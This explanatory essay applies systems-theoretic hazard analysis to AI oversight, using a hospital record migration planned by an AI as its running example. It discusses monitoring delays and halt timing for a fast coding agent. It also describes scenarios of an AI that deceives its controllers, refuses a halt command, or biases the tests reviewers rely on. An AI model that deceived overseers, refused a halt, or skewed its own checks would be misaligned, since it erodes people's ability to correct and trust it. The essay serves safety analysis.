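Some of their scenarios involve an AI that deceives its controllers, but many don't. In one, the AI understands the system's purpose better than its controller does and refuses a command that would create a hazard. At the hospital, the reviewer might order a halt just after the software has locked the old system, when the wards have no charts. A planner that refused to stop until it had unlocked the old system would be protecting patients. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the refusal alone whether the planner was right or was putting the migration first, and if the hospital let the planner decide when to obey, the reviewer could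 no longer rely on the "halt" command.

Barrett and colleagues' table covers only a human controlling a system that contains an AI, while that system is in operation. It leaves out AI systems that act as controllers, groups of AI agents, and the managers and regulators above the human. Barrett and colleagues call the list of causes preliminary and incomplete, and they leave open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than people. They found it straightforward to apply to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. They didn't compare it with other methods, so it is best used as a list of prompts for an analyst already doing STPA.

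The hospital only partly fits this scope. The reviewer's control over the planner fits, but the planner also controls the executing software, which makes it an AI controller of the kind the scope excludes.

### Stopping the agent in time

Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI may act too fast for people to react. The people then have to predict what it will do, and they may predict badly. A written plan makes prediction easier, but once it is running, anyone who wants to stop a hazard has to satisfy a timing condition:

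time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to the hazard

The three steps on the left happen one after another. Their total and the time to the hazard are measured from the same event, such as the command that begins to go wrong. "Time to decide" includes waiting for permission.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) takes a realistic figure for detection from OpenAI, which reported in March 2026 that its monitoring of internal coding agents had a review delay of 30 minutes. If an agent made one change every two seconds, it would make 900 changes before anyone looked. If the reviewer then needed five minutes to decide and one minute to stop the agent, the total would rise to 1,080.

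The real exposure could be longer, because Carlucci and colleagues count the 30 minutes from the end of the agent's session. An agent that works for an hour at this speed will have made 1,800 changes before the 30 minutes begin.

Most of those changes may be harmless, but the time to the hazard depends on the earliest dangerous one. If the fortieth change makes the hospital's records public, the hazard exists 80 seconds into the session, and a reviewer who looks half an hour later can only limit the damage.

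Carlucci and colleagues write a constraint for this problem, but its wording compares the delay in oversight, a time, with the agent's "operational velocity", a speed. The inequality avoids this mismatch. Their fallback constraint is clearer: if the agent gets ahead of its overseers, the system must slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. To limit the agent to ten unseen changes in 30 minutes, the hospital would have to make it work 90 times more slowly, at one change every three minutes. Holding back output slows the agent less, because it can keep working on a copy while the live records stay as they are until someone has looked at the changes.

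Some hazards occur too quickly for any monitor to prevent them. Under STPA's worst-case assumption, a folder of patient records is hazardous as soon as it becomes public, so the hospital has to block the command that would expose the folder before that command runs. Approval in advance also acts before the hazard, and the reviewer can spend days on a plan that hasn't started.

The same inequality covers the constraints that apply when prevention fails, with the time to the loss on the right-hand side. SC-4 requires the hospital to detect bad medication records and give clinicians the right information before treatment is affected. Suppose the software switches the terminals at 5:15 a.m., some of the doses are wrong, and nurses start giving drugs at 6:00, which leaves the hospital 45 minutes. If an alert takes 30 minutes to reach the reviewer, she needs 10 to understand it, and phoning every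 ward takes another 10, the last ward hears at 6:05. By then a patient may already have had the wrong dose, even though everyone did their job correctly.

### A coding agent and its overseers

The rest of Carlucci and colleagues' paper deals with a larger version of the hospital's problem. They analysed a generic frontier AI company that lets an AI agent write code for the company's own systems. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

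The study used public documents and no operational data from any company. It based its imaginary developer on the safety frameworks and other publications of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. It then analyzed this developer with STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), STPA and FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). STECA is used to find gaps in a description of how a system should work, and FRAM is used to find ways ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm.

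STECA produced about 50 items across 21 control relationships. They are not all missing controls. Many concern controls that the documents do describe, and ask whether they are strong enough, for example whether a 30-minute delay suits such a fast agent. The more serious gaps concern who is in charge. The documents describe four control actions without naming anyone to perform them:

- keeping up to date the policy on which sensitive resources the AI may use
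- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents describe four enforcement mechanisms, including a list of commands that the agent may run without approval, but they name no author for the policies behind them. Human and automated code reviewers judge each change separately, so no one is explicitly responsible for noticing how small exceptions add up over a year.

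Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can expand the AI's use before an audit is complete, but nobody has the matching power to reduce it. Their own table weakens this finding because it lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Nobody has the narrower power to pull back a model already in use when people lose confidence in it.

As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, the companies may well have owners for all these tasks and not publish their names, so the result covers only what an outsider can verify. A hospital can run the same check on itself with full information, by writing a name next to every command in its control structure. "Halt" is a good command to start with because it may be needed at night or on a weekend.

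Their STPA includes a case in which the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. In one scenario, the team recognises the danger but has to follow a slow approval procedure. In another, the warning waits in a queue. Both scenarios violate the timing condition even though no component is broken.

In other scenarios, the stop command arrives but doesn't end the danger. Programs that the agent started may keep running after it stops, or an automated system may already have picked up the agent's output. The hospital should worry most about a command that interrupts an operation halfway. If the reviewer halts the migration after the software has deleted a table but before it has written the replacement, the stop command itself causes the damage.

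A language model generated about 250 scenarios for this analysis, and a second instance grouped them into a few dozen types. The researchers checked the results but warn that the model's help may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They offer the scenarios as candidates for a company to check against its real controls, and don't rank them because they have no data on frequency or severity. Fillingham also worked on the paper by Barrett and colleagues, so agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation.

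### How working controls lose their strength

With FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues asked how the company could lose control even if every safeguard worked as designed. They describe four patterns.

Safeguards can loosen together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the agent writes more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures, such as deadlines and false alarms, weaken every safeguard, so a problem that gets past one is likely to get past the rest.

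Replacing the model can create a gap immediately, because the company tuned its monitoring to the old model's behaviour. The third pattern develops over months. The agent reads the company's code before writing more, and a growing share of that code is its own, including the tests and documentation that reviewers use to decide what is normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests may come to reflect it.

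The fourth pattern applies directly to plan review. The agent submits its code with an explanation, and a human reviewer who reads the two together tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the explanation anchors even a careful, unhurried reviewer. The hospital's reviewer could ask for the planner's explanation as a separate document and open it only after she has tracked the four variables through the steps herself. It is unknown how much this would help, because the study didn't measure how strong the effect is.

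The same caution applies to all four patterns. FRAM normally depends on watching people at work, but these patterns come from documents about how the work is supposed to be done. They are plausible and resemble how controls have decayed in other industries, but Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of them is happening at an AI developer. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls.

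### Recording assumptions and watching them

Drift matters little for a single migration, but the hospital will use the planner again if this one goes well. After twenty good plans, the reviewer may read the next one less closely, and a manager may ask why the hospital still pays for printed charts. Barrett and colleagues describe how people take a period without accidents as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary, when they may only have been lucky.

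Leveson proposes leading indicators as a remedy in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). These are signs of rising risk that people can observe before an accident. Her main example is the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which released toxic methyl isocyanate gas in 1984. The plant was losing money, and its owner, Union Carbide, had ordered cuts. The plant turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed any chance of an early warning. A company that relaxes its monitoring because there are too many alerts runs a similar risk.

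The chemical industry has spent decades looking for indicators that would work at any plant, such as a maintenance backlog, but Leveson sees little progress. She instead derives indicators from the assumptions behind each system's own safety controls. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) give four steps for doing this: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and the assumptions they depend on, develop indicators, and plan what to do. Analysts can find the vulnerabilities with STPA or by studying past accidents.

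The hospital has written down seven assumptions behind its check on the switch-over. It can add assumptions about the review itself and choose a warning sign for each.

| Assumption | Warning sign | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and devices take medication information only from the terminals. | A new device or program connects to a record system. | Add it to the control structure and repeat the analysis before the next plan. |
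| Staff copy every paper prescription into the new system correctly. | A sample of paper charts contains prescriptions that the system lacks. | Keep the affected wards on paper until someone has entered the rest. |
| The reviewer notices violations of the constraints. | She approves a practice plan that contains a known violation. | Have a second person review every plan. |
| Someone can halt the software in time. | A drill takes longer than the timing condition allows. | Slow the software down or hold back its changes. |
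| The planner behaves as it did when the hospital tested it. | The supplier replaces the underlying model. | Suspend approvals until the staff have repeated the tests. |

If a reviewer approves 98 plans out of 100, the planner may be very good, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The practice plan, which contains a deliberate error and which the hospital never intends to run, helps to tell the two apart.

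Nobody can monitor every assumption, so the hospital has to choose which ones to monitor. Leveson's distrust of probabilities applies to this choice too. By her account, engineers had calculated the probability of an accident as one in a billion or less for several systems that later had one, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. Informal estimates are also biased, because people find slow, cumulative changes harder to imagine than dramatic events and judge them less likely. This makes drift especially easy to dismiss.

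Leveson's case for indicators relies heavily on evidence from accidents, and she admits that the signs may be recognisable only in hindsight. Bhopal doesn't show how many other plants had leaking valves and vacant posts but never had a disaster. If an indicator often gives false warnings, there will be pressure to ignore or relax it, as with any other alarm. This is less of a problem when each indicator is tied to a specific assumption, because the hospital then learns from a warning that something its safety argument depends on is no longer true, even if no accident is near.

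Somebody also has to act on the warning. Two years before the Bhopal accident, an audit reported most of the practices that led to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure the plant corrected them. Leveson describes a tendency to explain away warnings that are stressful or conflict with other goals. The hospital can make warnings harder to explain away by agreeing in advance how to respond to each one, and by giving a named person the authority to suspend the planner without first persuading the manager who wants the migration finished.

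## How well STPA finds hazards

The hospital's reviewer can check a plan only against hazards that somebody has found. Engineers have mostly judged how well STPA finds hazards by applying it to a system that others had already analysed with an older method, then comparing the two lists of hazards.

### Comparisons with older methods

Three older methods come up repeatedly. Analysts who draw a fault tree start from an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from each part, list the ways it can fail, and follow the effects forward. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's design looking for deviations as well as failures, asking, for example, what would happen if a pipe had no flow.

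STPA's proponents have claimed that it finds more than any of the three. *An STPA Primer* (2013), whose first chapter is by Leveson, calls the causes that STPA identifies a "superset" of those found by other techniques. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every evaluation STPA had found all the causal scenarios the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 paper. She says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have weaknesses. They often use very simple systems and compare STPA beginners with HAZOP experts.

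The comparison she rates highest comes from a fertiliser plant, where a system with automatic and human controls removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed the system and produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, control actions and procedures. Independent reviewers then looked for gaps, but the plant still had a hydrogen fire after it started running. This happened partly because nobody had required a valve supplying seal gas to close when another unit, the methanator, shut down.

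A second team later applied STPA to the same design. According to Leveson, its members knew nothing about the fire and used only information from before the plant opened. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the system less well. Unlike the HAZOP team, it made recommendations that would have prevented the fire. The HAZOP team had also given too little attention to missing logic in the automatic controllers, conflicting commands from different controllers, and operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation.

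This is good evidence that STPA can reveal a serious flaw that a careful HAZOP missed, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The plant had already had an accident that the HAZOP failed to anticipate when the STPA team began, so on that flaw STPA could only match the HAZOP or do better. A fairer sample would include plants where an STPA came first and an accident followed anyway. The STPA team was meant to be unaware of the fire, but it could ask questions about the system, and the answers could have revealed something about it. Thomas is a listed author of the study. Leveson gives no count of STPA recommendations to compare with the 436.

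The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, also ran a test with a hidden accident. Thomas describes it as a blind study that applied several methods to a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system to see which could identify the accident. Leveson and Thomas say that in some tests of this kind only STPA found the cause. But EPRI concluded from its wider research on digital control systems that no single method can deal with all their hazards. Engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees for use in nuclear plants.

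Kim describes two more cases in slides about using STPA on subsea equipment. Two people spent three months applying STPA to the US missile defence system, which had already been through the standard analyses, and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months to fix them. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree, plus further hazards. Thomas lists a JAXA cargo spacecraft among the applications of his own version of the method, so that comparison was probably not independent of him. The missile defence result may not be due to STPA itself, since a second team using an older method might also have found new flaws.

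At the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, analysts used STPA on a backup cooling system for the refuelling pool. They found every hazard scenario that a combination of older techniques had already identified, which fits the "superset" claim.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is in a position closer to the hospital reviewer's, because its staff may have to judge an STPA that a power company has submitted. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum held in response. The 59 participants ranged from summer hires to people with more than twenty years' experience. Using STPA, they found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas led the project, and the sessions were exploratory training that people attended when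 their other work allowed. The sessions show that regulators can learn STPA, but they were not a controlled test of it.

The evidence on AI systems is thinner. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found human and organisational causes in a frontier-AI setting. Carlucci and colleagues drew their scenarios for a coding agent from public documents, and Doshi and colleagues tested their calendar rules only in a model. We can't tell from either result what share of a working agent's hazards an analyst would find. Researchers could learn more by copying the fertiliser study. They would give a team the design of an AI system that later caused an accident the team had never heard of, and see whether the team found the cause.

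### Why the counts don't measure completeness

Let H be the set of all hazards in a system and S the set that analysts find with STPA. The completeness of their work is the share of H that they found:

completeness = |S ∩ H| / |H|

Nobody can calculate what share of all hazards STPA finds, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can report only how many hazards each method found and how many both methods found.

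Suppose one team at the hospital finds 10 hazards with a fault tree, and another finds the same 10 and 15 more with STPA. If the migration has 30 hazards in all, the second team has found 83 per cent of them, but if it has 100, the team has found 25 per cent. The two lists would be the same in either case, so comparing them doesn't show what share of the hazards STPA found.

The counts also depend on how analysts write their entries. An analyst could list "The software switches the terminals when records are missing" once, or once for each of twelve wards. The longer list would give the reviewer no new information.

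A hidden accident partly avoids this problem because the researchers know of at least one hazard that belongs in H and can check whether a method found it. They would need many such tests to estimate a success rate, and even then the rate would apply only to hazards that have already caused accidents.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch tells them roughly how large the whole population is. In principle two analysts working separately could do the same with hazards. If the first finds n₁ hazards, the second finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

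N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one analyst lists 20 hazards, another lists 25, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together the analysts have found 35, so about 15 are still missing.

The formula assumes that the second analyst is as likely to find a hazard the first missed as one the first found. This is often untrue in hazard analysis. Nobody told the hospital's staff about the pharmacy's dispensing cabinet, so both analysts would miss it. The hazard analysts at the Moerdijk chemical plant likewise shared the designers' mistaken belief about the catalyst. Shared blind spots make the two lists more alike, which raises m and makes the estimated total too low, so the analysts would wrongly appear nearly finished.

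Thomas and colleagues report a related worry among NRC staff, who were most concerned about a safety system that has no differently designed backup and is considered safe largely because an STPA, or a similar analysis, is said to have identified every significant hazard. A hospital that approved a migration only because it satisfied the constraints would be relying on the same claim. The reviewer should therefore insist that hospital staff be able to restore the old record system, even if the plan passes every check.

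### Analysts, probabilities and labour

Two competent people can produce different analyses of the same system. The NRC staff pointed out that the quality of an STPA depends on who performs it, and that they had no criteria for judging an analyst's competence or results. They also didn't have a good understanding of what else affects the quality.

Thomas and colleagues answer that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results. They recommend including an STPA expert as a facilitator who checks the work for gaps. Becoming an expert takes an extensive 80-hour course and work on a few large projects. Their evidence comes largely from observing the sessions and asking participants for their views. A stronger test would have several teams analyse the same system independently, then measure how far they agreed.

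The hospital can do a small version of this with little effort by having two people fill in the table for the switch-over separately, then discuss every row on which they differ. A disagreement may come from carelessness, or from one person knowing something about the wards that the other doesn't.

Regulators and managers also object that STPA produces no probabilities. The NRC assesses risk by asking what can go wrong, what the consequences would be and how likely it is. STPA identifies what can go wrong and links it to the consequences. Thomas and colleagues say only that its findings can inform an estimate of likelihood, for example by revealing a control panel that makes mistakes more likely or an assumption that nobody wrote down. The estimate itself still has to come from another method. Leveson's distrust of such estimates is a fair reply, but a manager with 300 scenarios and enough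 money to deal with 20 still has to choose among them.

Labour is the biggest obstacle to using STPA on plans. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly the work can grow. A system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per command. If each of those has four kinds of loss scenario, analysts have 320 scenarios to consider. By the same arithmetic, a sixty-step plan with a different command at each step could have 960. At five minutes per scenario, a reviewer would need 80 hours to check the plan for a migration that is supposed to take a weekend.

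Proponents reply that STPA costs less than the alternatives. Leveson says comparisons in other industries found it cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once people have training and experience. In the fertiliser study, the STPA team was less than half the size and worked for less than half the time, which comes to under a quarter of the person-hours if everyone worked throughout. Leveson adds that researchers still need to compare STPA's costs with HAZOP's.

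Even so, an analysis that is practical for a fertiliser plant can take far too much work for a plan that runs once. The missile defence analysis took about six person-months. That is a small part of the cost of a missile system, but no hospital would put that much effort into analysing a single weekend's migration. Reusing the first analysis would reduce the work for later migrations, but staff could reuse little if a general-purpose planner submitted dozens of unrelated plans a day. Reviewing those plans with STPA would require an AI to do much of the analysis.

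### Letting an AI do the analysis

Raeisdanaei and colleagues, members of a solar-car racing team and students at the University of Toronto, tested whether a language model could do STPA's most repetitive steps. People wrote the losses and hazards and drew the control structure. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o this text and an image of the drawing, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for the aircraft brakes in the STPA handbook. Annotators familiar with STPA rated each one.

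| Rating | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

In earlier tests that the researchers cite, which used older models and different prompts, about half of the output or less was correct. The improvement is encouraging, but the almost perfect score for loss scenarios is hard to trust. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite that can't collect data. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 were linked to those extra hazards, and the annotators marked all 22 correct and useful. One of these scenarios was a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Without those 22, the number of useful scenarios falls from 49 to 27.

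The handbook is public, so the model may also have been trained on the answers, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge, although they found most of the output new compared with the examples in the prompt. Their test also measured only whether the 100 items were right, not what was missing. Missing items matter more to a safety reviewer, because she can cross out a useless scenario in seconds but may never notice that a dangerous one isn't there.

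In a second experiment, the model judged which hazards could lead to which losses, using 75 hazard-loss pairs from five of the handbook's examples. It found every link given in the handbook and proposed nine more, some of which were reasonable. For example, it linked needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with injury to a non-patient, a link missing from the handbook. An AI can evidently find an omission in experts' work when people have already written down both the hazard and the loss.

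*Who Analyses the Analyser?* has the model do more of the analysis. Its tool prompts a model for the losses, hazards and control structure, then creates a blank entry for each of the four types of unsafe control action for every command. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This stops the model from skipping a type, but the table covers only the controllers and commands the model listed. If the model omits the dispensing cabinet from the control structure, the tool creates no entries for it and doesn't flag the omission.

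The researchers ran the tool with five companies' models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar totals, so a hospital that tested one model twice could easily take the similar totals as a sign that the analysis was thorough. The researchers had no safety engineers rate the entries, so it is unclear whether the longer lists were better.

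One model's answers broke off in eight places, and the tool recorded those entries as "not applicable". It logged each case, so an auditor could find them later, but a reviewer who read only the finished table would think somebody had considered the command and found no danger. The tool should label unanswered entries separately.

The main experiment tested whether models could rediscover the tool's own safety principles by analysing its design. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, together produced text matching 18 of the 21 principles for the tool's output and all 8 for the machinery around it. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, matched 12 and 3. But the researchers had put all 29 principles in the prompt and then searched the analysis for words associated with them, so a model could score well by repeating the prompt.

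*Who Analyses the Analyser?* partly addresses the concern about copying by also reporting three runs of the weaker pair with no principles in the prompt. These runs matched an average of 4.7 of the 8 machinery principles, compared with 3 when the prompt included the full list. The matches therefore don't depend on copying the prompt, but they may still come from the description of the tool, which mentions features such as its audit log. In another run, that description was expanded from 66 words to 490 without adding any components, and the number of matches rose from 4 to all 8. So the score partly depends on how much text the model is given. The paper reports that all its experiments together cost some tens of dollars, which makes the labour problem look solvable, but they didn't test whether the cheap analysis finds what a human team would find.

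### When the planner derives its own constraints

A hospital with too many plans to analyse might ask the AI planner, or a second copy of it, to write the constraints as well. The reviewer would then see a plan, a long list of constraints and a report that the plan satisfies them all. The report should hardly increase her confidence in the plan, because the constraints are based on the same beliefs as the plan.

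Suppose the planner has no record of the dispensing cabinet. Its plan leaves the cabinet connected to the old system, and its hazard analysis omits the cabinet too, so no constraint covers it and the plan passes. An honest mistake about the hospital is enough to cause this, and the constraints were supposed to protect patients from such mistakes.

A second copy of the same model would probably agree with the first, which makes the review look stronger than it is. If each copy finds 30 hazards and 29 are on both lists, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of about 31, so the reviewer would conclude that the list is almost complete. If both copies miss the same hazards as the planner, the true number could be twice that.

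Using another company's model should help, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* pooled the results of four models from three companies, and the combined text matched 17 of the 21 output principles, the same number as the best model alone. This is only a keyword count for one tool, but it is a reason not to assume that models from different companies have different blind spots.

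The hospital can make better use of an AI analyst by dividing the work as Raeisdanaei and colleagues did. The staff write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure, and the model fills in the hundreds of entries that follow. The staff should finish the constraints before the planner submits anything. They should not let the planner write the description of the hospital's systems that the analyst works from, because the experiment with longer descriptions suggests that whoever writes it influences which hazards the analyst finds.

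The staff can also let the model add constraints but never remove one. A mistaken addition may conflict with another constraint or cause the staff to reject a good plan, which somebody will then investigate, but a mistaken removal could go unnoticed until a patient receives the wrong drug. For the same reason, people should spend their limited time on the entries the model marked "not applicable" and on the boxes in the control structure.

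Some facts, such as which devices connect to the old record system, also have to come from a source other than the planner or the analyst. The hospital's network records would show that the dispensing cabinet connects to it, even if neither the plan nor the analysis included a check with the pharmacy.

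## How STPA was extended to deliberate attacks

So far, nobody has wanted the hospital's migration to go wrong. But criminals could copy the medication records and threaten to publish them, or somebody with a grudge could change a patient's dose. Security specialists often begin by asking who might attack, what those people want and how skilled they are. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) instead proposed STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), which begins with the losses, as STPA does, and considers attackers only near the end.

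### Starting from losses instead of attackers

A team of security, operations and subject experts first agrees on the losses, then looks for the vulnerable states that lead to them. Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* defines "vulnerability" the same way as "hazard" and counts intentional losses as accidents. The hospital's hazard H-2, that unauthorised people can read medication records, is therefore also a vulnerable state.

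One reason for this order is that there are far fewer losses than attackers. The hospital has three losses and three hazards, but it could never list every thief, former employee and foreign government that might attack it. To rank them, it would have to guess their motives and skills. A defence against the most sophisticated attacker may also fail to stop a simple one. The hospital could encrypt its network against a foreign intelligence service and still lose records to a visitor who finds an unlocked terminal.

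Young and Leveson also want investigators to look beyond the attacker when they explain a loss. After a theft of records, the hospital would ask why the permissions were open as well as who exploited them. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) defends a joint definition of safety and security on practical grounds. She argues that people can define the words however they like, so definitions should be judged by the solutions they lead to.

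Starting from losses has a drawback, because an attacker may want something the hospital never thought of losing. For example, criminals could take over the new server and use it to attack other companies while leaving every medication record intact and private. None of the hospital's three losses covers this, but a specialist who started from attackers' motives would probably think of it.

### Adding deliberate causes

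The first three steps of STPA-Sec are the same as in STPA, because switching the ward terminals when records are missing from the new system is unsafe whether it happens by accident or on purpose. In the fourth step, analysts explain how an unsafe control action could occur, and STPA-Sec adds people who cause it deliberately.

| Where the loop goes wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
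| Feedback | The comparison program reads the wrong copy and reports a match. | An intruder writes a false match into the log. |
| Controller's rules | A programmer leaves out the check for a match. | An intruder deletes the check. |
| Command | A technician sends the switch command to the live system during a test. | Somebody with a stolen password sends it. |
| Controlled process | A disk fault destroys records after the comparison. | An intruder deletes records after the comparison. |

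Both causes in each row leave clinicians relying on incomplete records, which SC-1 forbids whatever the cause. This is the core of the argument that intent doesn't matter. An air defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may fire on it, whether a fault or a trick caused the mistake. Investigators may never learn which it was. Defenders can also control their own system's design much more than other people's intentions.

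The argument works for the constraint itself, but a check that enforces the constraint against accidents may not enforce it against attackers.

### An interlock and a false reading

Zave and Jackson's framework helps to explain the difference. A check S establishes a requirement R only with the help of domain assumptions K. In an accident, an assumption turns out to be false by mistake or bad luck. An attacker can choose which assumption to make false, and when. Let K_fixed be the assumptions that an attacker with a particular kind of access can't make false. The check protects against that attacker only if he also can't alter the check, and if:

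S, K_fixed ⊢ R

Some checks pass this test easily. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Cyber Vulnerabilities in ICS* (2019) lists three ways to enforce security constraints: design, procedures, and social controls such as regulation and insurance. Its examples of design include interlocks, which prevent a system from entering a dangerous state. The hospital could get a similar effect by copying the records to a disk, unplugging it and locking it in a safe. Neither a hacker abroad nor a faulty program can overwrite a disk that isn't connected to anything. Someone with a key to the safe could still destroy the disk, so the hospital has to ask who can physically reach it.

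The software may switch the terminals only after the log shows a match. This rule assumes that only the comparison program can write that entry. If an intruder writes a false match to the log, the software will follow the rule and still switch the terminals to bad records.

The hospital could add a second source of information. Suppose pharmacists compare a random 300 of the 10,000 prescriptions with the printed charts. If a conversion error has changed 1 per cent of the prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about:

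1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If an intruder has changed a single patient's prescription, the chance that the sample includes it falls to 300 in 10,000, or 3 per cent. The sample is a good check on a faulty program but almost useless against somebody who wants to harm one patient, because an attacker can deliberately make a change small enough to escape it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Nourian and Madnick (2014) analysed the attack in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems* using CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), which investigators use after an accident. Their study therefore applies STAMP to security, but does not apply STPA-Sec.

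The plant's operators used supervisory software to send commands to small industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges, and sensors sent results back. Stuxnet inserted itself into this loop. It ran the centrifuges at their highest speed and then their lowest, regardless of what the operators had requested, and sent false results to the supervisory software to hide the damage. Because it gave its own commands, it didn't need to trick the operators into giving a harmful one.

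Nourian and Madnick identified five threats to the whole system and derived a constraint from each. Three of their conditions are below, each with the assumption it depends on.

| What must hold | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Controllers receive the correct results. | Nobody falsifies the data between the centrifuge and the controller. |
| Centrifuges run at the speed the controllers request. | The commands come from the real controllers. |
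| The system detects tampering with operations and messages. | The detector receives data that the attacker hasn't altered. |

All three depend on genuine data or genuine commands. An interlock that mechanically limited the centrifuges' speed would keep them from spinning too fast even if every computer in the plant were infected, but it wouldn't stop Stuxnet from slowing them down. Centrifuges have to pass through low speeds whenever they start or stop, so engineers can't make those speeds physically impossible.

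Nourian and Madnick then traced sixteen control loops in the plant. Five contributed directly to the threats, and within those five they listed 35 more specific threats. Many of these threats involved missing checks on inputs, results or who had sent a command. For example, one loop could not detect a malicious speed request because the request came from an authorised source.

One of Nourian and Madnick's remedies is a controller that simulates each operation and compares the predicted results with the reported ones. This would catch a crude forgery, but malware that reported exactly what the simulation predicted would pass the check. They say the plant's operators could already run a similar comparison. Malware could also deliver false results to the operators before a check lower in the system had finished.

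Their other main remedy is authentication. A sensor could sign each reading with a secret key, so that a program between the sensor and the controller couldn't forge one. But Nourian and Madnick write that Stuxnet also infected the sensors' built-in software, and an infected sensor can put a valid signature on a false reading.

The plant did have one physical barrier, since its network had no connection to the outside world. Nourian and Madnick think an insider probably carried Stuxnet in on a USB drive or a maintenance laptop. The barrier depended on nobody bringing an infected device across it.

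They did their analysis knowing how the attack had worked, so it is weak evidence that STAMP would have predicted Stuxnet. They also argue that failure modes and effects analysis would have missed some of the threats, because a sensor that responds normally counts as healthy. They may be right, but they did not carry out a failure modes and effects analysis for comparison.

### A comparison with threat modelling

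In threat modelling, the more conventional approach, analysts look for ways an attacker could compromise a system. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applied three methods to the same model of a ship. With STRIDE, analysts check each component for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. With CORAS, they diagram how threats could lead to harm, relying largely on brainstorming.

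The STPA-Sec analysis covered one command, in which the engine controller starts a pump that changes the water level in the ballast tanks. The wrong level could unbalance or sink the ship. Sahay and colleagues listed 17 unsafe control actions for this command. They also used STRIDE to rate six threats for each of three components, and seven of the 18 entries were rated high risk.

The 17 and the 18 aren't comparable, because the 17 are ways a command could be unsafe and the 18 are kinds of attack on a component. The 17 also include repeats, because Sahay and colleagues list three reasons the engine controller might be compromised (a human, a failed component or an outside hacker) once for giving the command and again for withholding it. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, these reasons are causes and belong in the fourth step. The same researchers carried out all three analyses and had no hidden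 attack or agreed list of threats to test the results against.

STPA-Sec connected the pump command to the loss of the ship, but it didn't show how a hacker could take over the engine controller. STRIDE was good at listing attacks but left out safety risks such as a worn-out pump. None of the three methods compared covered how easy a weakness would be to exploit or how skilled the attacker was. Sahay and colleagues recommend using the threats from STRIDE as an input to STPA-Sec. The hospital could do this by applying STRIDE's six categories to each command and each piece of feedback in its control structure.

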